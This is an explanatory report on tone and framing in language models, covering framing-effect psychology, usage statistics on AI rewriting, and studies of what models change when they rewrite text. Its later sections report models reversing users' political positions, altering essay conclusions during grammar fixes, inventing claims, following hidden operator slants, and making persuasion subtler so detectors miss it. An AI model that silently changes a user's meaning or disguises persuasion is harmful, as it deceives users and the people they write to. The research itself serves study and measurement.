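# Tone and Framing in Language Models: Everyday Rewriting and the Risk of Manipulation

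## What tone and framing are, and how much they move people

A language model is a computer program that writes text in response to instructions in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People routinely use them for rewriting, which here means asking a model to change the wording of an existing text while keeping its meaning. They might want a politer email to a landlord, a shorter report, or a warmer answer to a customer. People can also misuse this ability by having a claim, a request or a piece of advice reworded in seconds, as often as they like, to look for a version that others will accept when they would have rejected the plain one.

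For decades before chatbots existed, psychologists studied how much wording moves people, working with human writers and readers. They found, roughly, that wording does move people, though usually a little, and that a wording which helps in one case may well hurt in another.

### One sentence, four changes

Tone is the manner of a text (polite, warm, formal, confident), as distinct from its content, which is the claims, evidence and recommendation it contains. Warmth is friendliness expressed in wording, such as greetings, praise, empathy or emojis. Framing is the choice of which aspect of a matter to present or stress, and how to word it. Researchers use the word for two different things. Equivalence framing describes the same fact in logically equivalent ways, while emphasis framing stresses some true considerations over others and so gives the reader different things to think about.

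Suppose a surgeon has written: "Ninety percent of patients survive this operation." Here is the sentence after a change of each kind.

| What changed | The new sentence |
|---|---|
| Tone | "Thank you for asking. Ninety percent of patients survive this operation." |
| Equivalence framing | "Ten percent of patients die in this operation." |
| Emphasis framing | "Most patients walk without pain after this operation." |
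| Content | "Don't worry, you'll come through this operation just fine." |

The last row sounds like a change of tone, and a model might well produce it if the surgeon asked for something more reassuring, but it leaves out a one-in-ten chance of death. The sentence about walking is a milder case. It may be true, but a patient who hears nothing else never learns the odds of survival. A surgeon who talks to a gardener about kneeling in the flower beds and to a grandparent about lifting children is using tailored framing. This means fitting the framing to what the surgeon knows about the recipient, such as their values, job or interests, without changing the recommendation.

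These distinctions matter because an experiment can show the effect of presentation only if the researchers hold the content fixed. If one group reads a plain message and another reads a model's rewrite, the second group may agree more. But if the rewrite also added two facts and dropped a caveat, the researchers can't tell whether tone made any difference. Holding content fixed is hard. A warmer version is often longer, and it may have a higher information density, meaning more checkable factual claims. Confidence is also hard to separate from content, because changing "this may work" to "this will work" changes both the manner and the odds the writer is claiming.

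Much framing research was not designed to hold content fixed. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) cites a count of 380 framing papers from 1997 to 2007, of which about 60 percent dealt with emphasis and only about 20 percent with equivalence. The standard example of emphasis is government aid to the poor, which a politician can present as a humanitarian act or as a spending problem. These descriptions give people different things to consider, so responding differently to them is not obviously irrational.

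Experiments also differ in what they measure. Some measure persuasion, which is a change in someone's attitude or belief caused by a message. Others measure reliance, which is whether people follow a system's advice when making a decision, whether or not they say they trust it. Some studies of AI-assisted writing measure distortion, which is a systematic difference between how readers perceive a writer's own text and how they perceive the AI-assisted version. A rewrite could easily have one of these effects without the others.

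### The disease problem

The most famous demonstration of equivalence framing is in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between two programs. Program A would save 200 people. Program B offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Program A, the certain option, was chosen by 72 percent, and Program B by 28 percent.

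Another 155 students read the same story with the outcomes counted in deaths. Under Program C, 400 people would die. Under Program D, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22 percent chose the sure Program C and 78 percent chose the gamble, although Program C has the same outcome as Program A, with 200 people living and 400 dying.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people value risky outcomes. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and each further unit of gain or loss counts for a little less than the one before. In the version the two published in 1992, a gain of *x* has a value of *x*^0.88, and a loss of *x* hurts by 2.25 times *x*^0.88. Leaving aside the theory's separate adjustment for probabilities, the sums come out like this:

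- Counted as lives saved, 200 for certain is worth about 106, and a one-third chance of 600 is worth about 93. The sure option wins.
- Counted as deaths, 400 for certain weighs about 195, and a two-thirds chance of 600 weighs about 186. (The factor of 2.25 multiplies both and changes nothing.) The gamble wins.

On this account, the words "saved" and "die" matter because they change the reference point. People who read "saved" start from 600 dead and count the survivors, while people who read "die" start from everyone alive.

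Later researchers have repeatedly found the same pattern, though it is usually weaker. *Online panels in social science research* reports that 73.7 percent of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, chose the sure option when the wording was about lives saved, compared with 41.0 percent when it was about deaths. The gap was about 33 points, compared with 50 among the original students. About a quarter of the workers had seen the problem before, but this made no detectable difference.

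To compare results across studies, researchers convert them into an effect size. The usual one, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individuals within a group. If *d* is 0.2 and you pick one reader at random from each group, the reader of the more persuasive version will hold the more favourable view about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if the two versions were equally persuasive. At 0.6, the figure is about 66. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Some researchers instead report a correlation, *r*, which is about half of *d* at the effect sizes relevant here.

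The framing effect in the disease problem has replicated better than most findings in psychology. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein, Ratliff and colleagues gave the problem to 6,271 people in 36 samples. The effect was smaller than in the original data, with a *d* of 0.60 against 1.13, but it was statistically significant in 86 percent of the samples and never significantly reversed. It varied little between laboratory and online participants, or between the United States and other countries. Kühberger cites a survey of over 100,000 people in 49 countries with almost the same result.

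It is less settled whether the two descriptions have the same content. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, while the gamble accounts for everybody. The psychologist David Mandel suggested that people therefore read the sure option as "*at least* 200". In *Exactly*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, Joe and Leif (2013) tested this objection by adding the word "exactly" and still found the effect.

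A harder test is to state both halves of the outcome, 200 people saved and 400 not saved. Kühberger reports that the effect then disappears, and that it can grow or even reverse depending on which halves the experimenter leaves out. But in the newest and best-powered study, *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026), the effect persisted when both descriptions were complete. DeKay gave 1,697 American adults choices about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire, and varied which good and bad outcomes each description mentioned. DeKay planned for 480 people in the comparison between complete descriptions, where an earlier experiment had found an effect with only 97. The famous result seems to be due partly to wording and partly to omission, and omission is closer to emphasis framing, or to a change in content, than to equivalence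 framing.

The choice between logically equivalent descriptions can also convey information. Kühberger describes an account by Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie in which speakers tend to describe a thing by whichever property is higher than they expected. For example, people call a cup half full when they had expected it to be empty. A listener can therefore reasonably take "200 saved" as a hint that 200 is a good result. That inference would be mistaken if the wording came from a model instructed to sound cheerful.

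### How large the effects are in ordinary messages

The disease problem asks people to choose between two epidemic programs with equal expected outcomes. They have little besides the wording to decide by, so even a small effect of framing may change their choice. Few everyday texts are like this, because people reading an email or a health leaflet have other reasons to weigh.

Communication researchers have pooled experiments on 30 choices in writing a persuasive message, such as whether to use a story or statistics, whether to include a joke, and whether to stress the benefits of acting or the costs of not acting. The experiments came from 1,149 studies with 280,591 participants. The median difference in persuasiveness between the two versions of a message was *r* = 0.10, or a *d* of about 0.2. This is about three points on an IQ-style scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation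 of 15.

The table shows some of the 30. Its last column gives the prediction interval, the range in which the result of a new, similar study would probably fall.

| Choice of message | Average *r* | Probable range in a new study |
|---|---|---|
| Gains or losses | 0.016 | −0.149 to 0.180 |
| Intense or mild language | 0.018 | −0.195 to 0.230 |
| Story or no story | 0.067 | −0.107 to 0.237 |
| Metaphor or plain wording | 0.070 | −0.119 to 0.254 |
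| Humour or none | 0.119 | −0.300 to 0.500 |
| Strong or weak arguments | 0.190 | −0.084 to 0.437 |
| More or less evidence | 0.225 | 0.040 to 0.395 |

When a range spans zero, the version that does better on average will sometimes do worse, and this was true for 28 of the 30 choices. Jokes, for example, help on average but can still backfire. Intensity of language is about the closest thing to pure tone in the table, and its average effect is indistinguishable from zero. The bottom two rows are changes of content, and they have the largest averages shown here. Experiments with chatbots also suggest that information moves people more than rhetoric does.

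The pooled data give little support for the idea that fitting a message to its audience or occasion makes it more persuasive. Even when researchers picked the most favourable condition for each choice, the typical gain in *r* was about 0.06, and specifying two conditions at once added next to nothing. They could only check conditions that earlier experimenters had recorded, so subtler ones may exist. There is also no good direct evidence on what happens when a writer combines several favourable features in one message, which a model can do easily.

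All these numbers measure the difference between two versions of a message, so two drafts that both persuade nearly everyone would score zero. Most of the experiments were also too small. The median study had 161 participants, but reliably detecting an *r* of 0.10 takes about 780. A single study of that size is weak evidence, whether it finds that a clever phrase has a striking effect or finds no effect.

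*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments and found that political framing had medium-sized effects on citizens' attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on their behaviour. Effects were small in the more realistic studies where people met competing frames. Much framing research concerns emphasis, so some of the medium-sized effect presumably comes from people responding to the considerations emphasised rather than to the phrasing.

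Studies of food also show a gap between opinion and action. Kühberger describes a meta-analysis of 25 such studies, in which a favourable description (the textbook example is "80 percent lean" instead of "20 percent fat") improved attitudes by a large *d* of 0.82 but intentions by only 0.05. Whether a wording "worked" can therefore depend on which of the two the researchers measured.

### Two routes to agreement

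To explain why a slight cue, such as a friendly greeting, matters in one case and not in the next, most researchers start from the Elaboration Likelihood Model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. People who care about a question, and have the time and knowledge to think about it, take the central route. They weigh the arguments, and good prose doesn't make a bad argument persuade them. People who are hurried, tired or indifferent take the peripheral route and go by surface cues, such as how expert the author sounds, how long the text is or how pleasant it is to read. In an early test, students read a proposal for a new compulsory exam. Those who thought it would affect them responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while those who thought it was ten years away responded mainly to whether the author was an expert. The two routes are the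 ends of a scale, and the same person moves along it during the day. According to the model, opinions that people form by weighing arguments should also last longer and guide behaviour better.

The model predicts that polished style will influence readers most when they care least about the subject. It is less helpful for telling a cue from an argument. A confident tone is a surface cue if the reader merely likes it, but it is evidence if confident advisers have usually turned out to be right. The model also does not imply that some people are simply gullible. Kühberger notes that in experiments on the related idea of fast and slow thinking, time pressure increased the effect of framing and deliberation reduced it, but attempts to link the effect to people's habitual thinking styles gave inconsistent results.

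### Persuasion and manipulation

An effect size measures how far people moved, not whether anyone wronged them. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, draws the usual distinction in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026). He describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as skipping that process by deceiving them. Manipulation here means influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement instead of giving them reasons they can inspect. Laws against it add other conditions, such as harm. By this definition, good evidence can properly change someone's mind a great deal, and even a tiny change can be manipulative if it took a lie.

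One technique can also combine the two. Of the 30 message choices in the pooled experiments, a sales trick called disrupt-then-reframe had the largest and steadiest effect (*r* = 0.287), although that figure is based on only 14 results with 1,106 participants. The seller first says something slightly confusing, such as giving a price in pennies, and then adds that it is a bargain. Listeners comply more often than when they hear only that it is a bargain. The trick appears to work because the listener is briefly confused, which is close to what people mean by bypassing judgement.

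A polite rewrite is not normally manipulative. If "Send me the invoice by Friday" becomes "Could you please send me the invoice by Friday? Thank you," the recipient learns of the same request and deadline, can refuse on the same grounds, and knows that people write this way whether or not they feel grateful. The rewrite creates no false belief, and removing the rudeness can help the recipient focus on the invoice. A rewrite becomes a problem if it falsely adds that everyone else has already paid, or softens the sentence until the deadline disappears. In both cases the problem is the changed content, which the politeness makes harder to notice.

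Emphasis framing is the difficult case. The surgeon who talks only about walking without pain gives a true reason that the patient can examine, but leaves out the most important fact. Whether that is manipulation seems to depend on what the patient needed to know, what they could easily have found out, and why the surgeon omitted the fact, none of which the sentence itself shows.

The strongest case for worry rests more on cost and selection than on any single phrase. A sender with a language model can produce thousands of versions of a message for very little money and keep whichever works, while each reader sees one version and can't know about the rest. Small effects can then matter a great deal, for instance in a close election. Simon cites an estimate that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, compared with $100 by traditional campaigning.

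The strongest reason not to be alarmed is that four decades of experiments have found very few wordings that reliably sway people, even when professionals were trying to. The effects tend to shrink when people hear the other side, or when they have to act rather than answer a questionnaire. Simon adds that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them.

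## Usage records: how often people ask models to change their wording

In the year to June 2025, about one in ten ChatGPT messages asked for an edit or critique of text the user had supplied. It is much harder to tell how many of those users wanted a different tone, because the companies that run chatbots mostly count topics and types of document. A request to fix the commas in an email falls into the same category as a request to make it sound less angry.

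### The ChatGPT count

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest count. The team, from OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, randomly sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and classified one message from each. They excluded deleted conversations and users who were under 18, weren't logged in, or had opted out of sharing messages for training. They also excluded all business, enterprise and education accounts, where people presumably write a good deal of formal correspondence.

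None of the researchers read the messages. Software removed personal details, and a language model then assigned each message to one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context. That context matters for requests about wording, since "a bit warmer" is unclear on its own. The team checked the model's labels against human labels on WildChat, a public collection of conversations whose users had agreed to share them.

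Writing made up 28.1 percent of all messages over the period. Editing or critiquing supplied text, the largest of the five writing categories, made up 10.6 percent of all messages. Writing was the most common use among work messages, at about 40 percent in mid-2025.

About two thirds of the writing messages asked ChatGPT to modify text the user had supplied. This figure is too broad to measure rewriting because it combines editing, translation, and generating arguments and summaries. David Deming, a co-author, gave the Harvard Gazette (2025) some typical cases: summarising documents, critiquing op-eds, cutting 1,000 words to 800, and translating a text into Farsi. Only the cut to 800 words is much like rewriting, and it also removes a fifth of the text.

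The 10.6 percent figure is a better guide, though it includes people who wanted criticism but no new text. It probably also misses some rewriting. If someone has ChatGPT draft a condolence note and then asks for a less stiff version, the classifier could reasonably label the second request as personal writing. The true share of requests about tone could therefore be higher or lower than 10.6 percent.

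The number of writing messages rose from roughly 160 million a day in mid-2024 to 630 million a year later, even though writing's share of all messages fell from 36 percent in July 2024 to 24 percent a year later. Total traffic grew almost sixfold, from 451 million messages a day in June 2024 to 2.6 billion in June 2025. If editing kept its usual proportion of writing, people were sending something like 240 million editing requests a day by then. This figure counts messages, and one user can send several about the same email.

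None of the 24 categories is for tone, although the researchers' instructions to the classifier include "Rewrite this email to make it more formal" as an example of asking ChatGPT to do a task.

### Figures from 2026

The newer records are larger but less specific about editing. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than a billion people use ChatGPT and that writing is still one of the three leading uses, along with practical guidance and finding information. OpenAI counts editing as "doing", along with coding and data analysis, and people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as elsewhere. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, tracks writing as one broad topic. The 10.6 percent from 2024–25 is still the most useful figure for editing alone, although it is getting old.

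In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that 20 percent of work conversations with Claude mainly produced documents and reports, and 7 percent mainly produced email drafts. The email drafts include both emails Claude wrote from scratch and emails it only softened. Users may supply much of the wording themselves, though. Anthropic estimated how many years of education a reader would need to understand each prompt and each reply. Claude's replies required about one year more than the prompts on average, but only 0.3 of a year more for email and about the same for blog posts. Anthropic suggests that people asking for such writing typically paste in a draft or source material that is already in the right register.

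Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) uses even broader categories. It analysed 105,000 samples of conversations with Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, from one week of February 2026 in North America. It classed 17 percent of the use as producing work and 19 percent as working with people. Softening an email to a colleague could plausibly belong to either category.

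These figures are good evidence that people use models for writing on a very large scale, and that much of this use involves text they already have. They are not enough to determine whether requests for politeness make up 1 percent or 5 percent of messages.

### Studies that look for tone

Researchers can do better by reading the requests themselves, but only with small samples. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 36 American undergraduates, containing 10,536 messages sent between December 2022 and January 2024. Two researchers developed a set of codes from 1,882 of the messages, and GPT-4o then labelled the whole collection.

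One of their codes, rewording, covers requests to change a passage's register, tone or length while preserving its meaning. Another, rhetoric, covers requests about how a passage comes across. Both belong to the Language Use category, which also includes grammar checks, synonyms and translation. Language Use was the smallest of the five categories, and students' use of it was concentrated in courses with a lot of writing.

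This is about the closest thing to a count of tone requests, but the examples show that the codes don't reliably separate tone from other requests. One student asked ChatGPT to "reword this to add details" about how a group had spent $11,000, which is a change of content. Many of the rhetoric examples are homework questions about metaphors in poems. "Can u make it a little funny", which is a request for a change of tone, appears under humour, in the category for how students relate to ChatGPT. The model and the human coders agreed more on Language Use than on any other category, so careless labelling probably isn't the main problem. People ask for changes in tone, changes in length and new facts in the same message, and a scheme that gives each message one label can record only one of these requests.

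Laboratory counts have the same difficulty. *GhostWriter* (2024) tested a writing tool that learns its user's style, and sorted the instructions people gave about selected passages. People most often asked the tool to expand the passage (53 requests), compared with 43 requests to rewrite it and 6 to condense it. The 43 rewrites included changes of tone ("Make this more positive"), but also of narrative perspective and intended audience. People choosing a style in a laboratory may also behave differently from people writing real messages, such as a reply to their landlord.

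*Rambler in the Wild* (2025), a diary study of a tool that turns dictated speech into prose, shows in more detail what users want. One participant asked for formal writing and correct grammar "but keep my meaning". Another wanted a diary entry to sound "more chill". A third asked for a passage to be "more intense", found the result too intense, and then asked for the man in it to sound scared and more anxious. That last request changes what the passage conveys about the man, although the user arrived at it by adjusting the tone. This participant also sent several messages about one passage, which is one reason why the share of messages that are rewriting requests is a poor guide to the share of people who make them.

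### Tone as a button

Much rewriting doesn't appear in chatbot records because software makers have built it into the programs where people already write. Apple's Writing Tools, released on iPhones and Macs in 2024, let users select text and choose a friendly, professional or concise version. The early version of Gmail's "Help me write" could formalise, elaborate on or shorten a draft. Microsoft's Copilot in Outlook lets users choose a draft's tone and length, and can also give feedback on how an email they wrote themselves is likely to come across. Grammarly, which began as a grammar checker, has shown users since 2019 whether their drafts sound friendly or confident, and now also rewrites them.

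These menus list tone changes, such as "friendly" and "formalise", alongside options that can change the content. "Concise" and "shorten" may require the model to decide which facts the reader can do without, and "elaborate" can lead it to add new ones. A user who taps several options in a row has little reason to notice when they have gone from changing the tone to changing the content.

A button also spares users most of the effort of describing what they want. A chatbot user might explain that the recipient is a former boss who dislikes fuss, while someone who taps "professional" usually explains nothing and gets a fairly generic version of professional prose.

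Sales figures give some idea of how many people have access to such tools. Microsoft's *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* (2026) reports more than 30 million paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot. That figure counts the licences employers have bought and doesn't measure how often people use Copilot to soften an email.

### Who gains from it

People writing in a second language are the most obvious beneficiaries of help with tone. Someone with an excellent vocabulary may still not realize that "I want you to send the contract" sounds like an order in English. Not everyone has a native speaker nearby, and asking a colleague to check every email is embarrassing. A model can correct the tone privately and with little effort. People who find social tone hard to judge, including many autistic people, can use a model in much the same way. They can also ask how a message is likely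 to strike its recipient before they send it, which is arguably more useful than a rewrite because they still decide what to change. None of the large usage records identifies either group, so the records can't be used to estimate how much of the demand comes from these users.

*PersonaMail* (2026) provides more direct evidence about delicate messages. Researchers watched people use a language model to write 24 emails in awkward situations, such as asking for a pay rise, negotiating the order of authors on a paper, or ending a collaboration. The participants found it tiring to put the tone they wanted into words. Several described spending 20 minutes thinking about nuances before they began, and when they explained themselves badly, the drafts had the wrong tone. Some wanted help working out their aims first. For this sort of email, deciding how firm or apologetic to be seems harder than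 producing polite sentences, and a button marked "friendly" doesn't help much with that decision.

A rewrite can be more valuable when the writer is annoyed. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) compared emails people wrote during a game to models' rewrites of them. The originals varied a lot, and some were curt, dismissive, or showed the player's irritation after repeated failures. The models made the emails more formal and empathetic, and changed those furthest from that style the most. According to the paper, many originals had the right message in the wrong tone, and a more professional version likely helped change the decision in the game.

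That is encouraging for people who write emails when angry, but it is only likely, because the models may have changed the arguments along with the tone. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), for example, essays by heavy users of a model relied more on statistics and expert opinion than essays by people who worked without one.

Rewriting that helps the sender can also hurt the recipient. A curt email is unpleasant to receive, but it shows that the sender is fed up, which a manager might want to know. If a model turns every complaint into the same courteous prose, the manager has to learn this from the content, and the sender may need to state the frustration that rudeness used to imply. Some writers resist this sameness in small ways. One *PersonaMail* participant complained that models always open with "I hope this message finds you well", and replaced it every time with a personal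 greeting.

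## Text comparisons: what changes when a model rewrites a draft

Someone who asks a model for a politer email normally wants the same message in a different tone. The most direct way to check whether they got it is to compare the two texts. Doing this by hand for ten thousand emails is very slow, so researchers mostly use software, and their results depend a good deal on what the software can detect.

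### A complaint, rewritten twice

The emails below are an invented illustration, not the output of any particular model. A customer has written:

> Your engineer never turned up on 3 March and I lost a day's pay. The boiler is still leaking. Fix it by Friday or refund my £180.

A polite version might be:

> Thank you for your help so far. It seems your engineer was unable to attend on 3 March, and I believe the boiler may still be leaking. I would be grateful if someone could visit by Friday, if possible. Otherwise, perhaps we could discuss a refund.

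And a short one:

> Engineer missed 3 March visit. Boiler still faulty. Please repair by Friday or refund £180.

| In the original | Polite version | Short version |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: the engineer never came | Less certain ("it seems"), with an excuse added | Kept |
| Claim: the customer lost a day's pay | Gone | Gone |
| Claim: the boiler is leaking | Less certain ("may still be") | Reduced to "faulty" |
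| Demand: repair by Friday | A request for a visit, "if possible" | Kept |
| Demand: otherwise refund £180 | A suggestion to discuss a refund, with no sum | Kept |

The polite version no longer demands anything, although "Could you please repair it by Friday, or else refund the £180?" would have kept the demand and still been polite. The short version is more faithful, but it leaves out the leak, which may be why the repair is urgent.

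### How researchers compare texts

Many researchers compute a similarity score. A language model turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point the same way. A cruder measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares how often each word occurs and is 0 when two texts use the same words in the same proportions. Both measures reduce the comparison of whole texts to a single number. The polite complaint would probably score as very similar to the original because it is still about an engineer, a boiler and a refund, even though the demands have gone. A rewrite that keeps every claim but changes the register throughout could easily score lower.

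A stance classifier is a program that estimates whether a text is for or against something. It would detect if a model turned the complaint into a testimonial, but not if the model dropped the £180. Its estimate can also change when only the wording has changed. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) tested controlled changes to the wording of political texts. Negations and opposites shifted language models' stance judgements most, but edits that preserved the meaning shifted them too. Some of the change in stance that a classifier measures may therefore be classifier error.

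Researchers can also show people both texts and ask, for example, which is more persuasive and by how much. People catch sarcasm and implication better than a similarity score does, and they find it easier to compare two texts than to grade one. But human judges are expensive, they disagree, and they answer only the question they are asked, so judges comparing the two complaints for persuasiveness might never mention the missing sum.

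Going through the claims one by one, as in the table, is closest to what the customer needs. But it is laborious, and researchers have generally done it only for selected examples or small samples.

### Correcting the grammar

A model asked to correct grammar should leave the content alone. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* tests whether models do, using 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert commented on each draft, and the student then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from expanding the essay to fixing only its grammar. The students' revisions show how people respond to the same feedback.

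The students' revisions moved the embeddings a little, in various directions. The models' revisions moved them much further, all in much the same direction, into a region that contained no student essays. The shift was largest when the models were asked to complete or expand an essay, but it was still clear when they were asked to make minimal edits or correct the grammar. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models used 40 to 87 percent more adjectives and 31 to 56 percent fewer pronouns.

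One student concluded that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, and that perhaps America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is close to the opposite. It also deleted "perhaps" but kept the claim that America was not ready, so the reason no longer supports the conclusion.

According to the paper, the models frequently changed a writer's conclusion in this way. That finding comes from reading the essays and is much less precise than the measurements. The embeddings can't confirm it, because making 86 essays more formal would also move them all in one direction. The expert's comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so a model told to fix only the grammar also received a list of problems with the argument. The comments could explain some of the altered arguments,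 but they probably don't explain the overall shift, since the models changed emotional language even more without them.

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), a much larger comparison covering more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets, found that polishing by a model kept the core content but made the texts more alike in style. The variance in their complexity fell by 21 to 50 percent. These findings are compatible with those of the smaller comparison, because an essay can keep its subject and main points and still lose a "perhaps" or have one of its reasons reversed.

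Some changes are hard to classify as either style or content. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) tracks 13 markers of style in personal narratives and finds that models moved them in the same direction whether they were told to "improve" the text or merely to "rewrite" it. Asking a model to preserve the author's voice made the changes smaller but mostly didn't alter their direction. The rewritten stories contained more abstract language and fewer causal connectives, such as "because". Deleting a "because" may leave the reader unsure what the writer thought caused what, even though it looks like a change of style.

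### Political posts that changed sides

The reversed argument in the student essays is a striking example, but there is no figure for how often such reversals happen. Rates are available for social media posts. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), from the Hasso Plattner Institute and Oxford, tested nine models from Meta, OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Alibaba. They wanted to imitate the "improve my post" button that LinkedIn offered for more than two years before dropping it in 2026.

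The researchers used Twitter posts on six subjects from a 2016 collection in which people had labelled each post as for or against its subject. They drew up to 200 posts from each side of each subject. In separate requests, they asked every model to improve each post, make it more engaging, and polish it, and they collected five answers to each request. They also gave the models a standing instruction to keep "the user's voice and meaning".

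To score the results, the team averaged the embeddings of the posts labelled "for" and did the same for those labelled "against". A text's score, from 0 to 1, depends on which average it is closer to. The final score combined five embedding models, and it matched the human labels for about 87 percent of the original posts.

The table shows how often a rewrite landed on the opposite side from the original, for one model from each company.

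| Model | Feminism: against to for | Climate change: against to for | Hillary Clinton: against to for | Atheism: for to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B (Google) | 61% | 57% | 12% | 19% |
| Ministral 3 8B (Mistral) | 59% | 50% | 16% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 52% | 47% | 11% | 17% |
| Qwen3 8B (Alibaba) | 30% | 22% | 5% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 19% | 15% | 2% | 2% |

Reversals in the other direction were usually much rarer. On feminism, none of the nine models turned more than about 4 percent of supportive posts into opposed ones. Larger models were not consistently safer. The 70-billion-parameter Llama reversed fewer anti-feminist posts than the 8-billion one (42 percent), but the larger Qwen reversed more than the smaller one (36 percent).

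Some rewrites clearly reversed the author's position. One post mocked the alarm about ice cracking in summer and carried a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral took the sarcasm literally, and its version cited invented "new research" on thinning Arctic ice and ended with #ClimateAction. Llama turned a post tagged #AbortionIsMurder into one tagged #ProChoice. Hostile posts often contain little except sarcasm or insult, so a model that removes the hostility to make a post more engaging may remove the only sign of what its author thinks. This would help explain why opponents of feminism fared so badly.

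The exact rates are uncertain. The classifier was least accurate on feminism, at 82 percent, and it may well treat friendly wording as support. The collection has only 361 posts on climate change, fewer than on any other subject. "Against atheism" is also a loose category. It includes a post joking about being asked whether the writer will become a vicar, and the classifier scored a rewrite that asked for prayers as more strongly against atheism. The true figure for Gemma on feminism could be much lower than 61 percent, but given the examples, it is unlikely that all the reversals are measurement errors.

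Most users would presumably notice if a model had reversed their opinion, and wouldn't post the result, so Tsirtsis and colleagues left reversals out of their main analysis and looked at rewrites that stayed on the author's side. Gemma 3 12B still shifted these posts towards support on every subject except atheism, and the other models mostly followed a similar pattern. In one case, a supporter of Donald Trump had written that liberals disliked his rise in the polls. Ministral's version included the words "Americans keep choosing him to lead", and the score rose from 0.71 to 0.98. A supporter could easily accept that rewrite as a livelier version of the same post, although it makes a new claim.

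A model's stated opinion on a topic does not reliably predict which way its edits will lean. The correlation between the two was 0.41, and on atheism the models tended to express favourable views while making people's posts less favourable.

### Persuasive wording, requested or not

Unlike these comparisons, *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2024) tested models that were told to change how persuasive a text sounded. GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mixtral rewrote short texts from sources where persuasion was likely, including clickbait, propaganda, presidential debates and charity appeals. They made half the texts sound more persuasive and half less, at about the same length. The resulting dataset, Persuasive-Pairs, contains 2,697 originals with their rewrites.

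Three people judged each pair, choosing the text with the more persuasive language and rating the difference as marginal, moderate or heavy. They could not call it a tie. Their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is good for such a vague quality. The judges nearly always recognised the toned-down version as less persuasive. They less often recognised the version meant to be more persuasive, perhaps because many of the originals already used a lot of persuasive language.

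The team then trained a small model to predict such judgements and used it to score new rewrites. Their most important finding for everyday rewriting was that putting different personas into Llama 3's system prompt substantially changed the amount of persuasive language, even though the request was only to paraphrase. A system prompt contains the standing instructions that a chatbot's operator gives the model, and users normally don't see it.

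Those models are now old, but hidden instructions still have this sort of effect. Tsirtsis and colleagues gave Gemma 3 12B system prompts with a range of ideological viewpoints and had it improve the same political posts. As the viewpoint became more conservative, the model's tilt in favour of abortion weakened and eventually reversed. A user who types "improve this post" can't tell from that request which viewpoint the operator has chosen. The recipient may also matter. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues have since reported stereotypical gender patterns in the persuasive language of messages that models draft for users.

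### Detecting a subtle rewrite

If software could reliably flag persuasive language, a hidden instruction of this kind would matter less. Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, tested this with Persuaficial, a benchmark of about 65,000 texts in six languages, released in January 2026. The source passages, which people had already labelled as persuasive, came from news articles, diplomats' posts and online debates. Four models produced three versions of each passage: a paraphrase, a more forceful version, and one whose persuasiveness was meant to be "more subtle and harder to detect". The models also wrote a new persuasive text from a one-sentence summary. Four language models then judged whether each text was persuasive without seeing the original.

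The researchers scored the detectors with F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines the share of flagged passages that really are persuasive with the share of persuasive passages that the detector flags. For English, the changes relative to the human originals were:

| What the model did | Average change in F1 |
|---|---|
| Paraphrased | −0.7% |
| Made the persuasion subtler | −20.4% |
| Made the persuasion stronger | +5.3% |
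| Wrote freely from a summary | +9.8% |

The pattern was the same in German, French, Italian, Polish and Russian, but the size of the drop varied a lot between detectors. On English news, GPT-4.1 Mini's score fell from 0.74 to 0.40 when the persuasion became subtler, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell only from 0.76 to 0.65.

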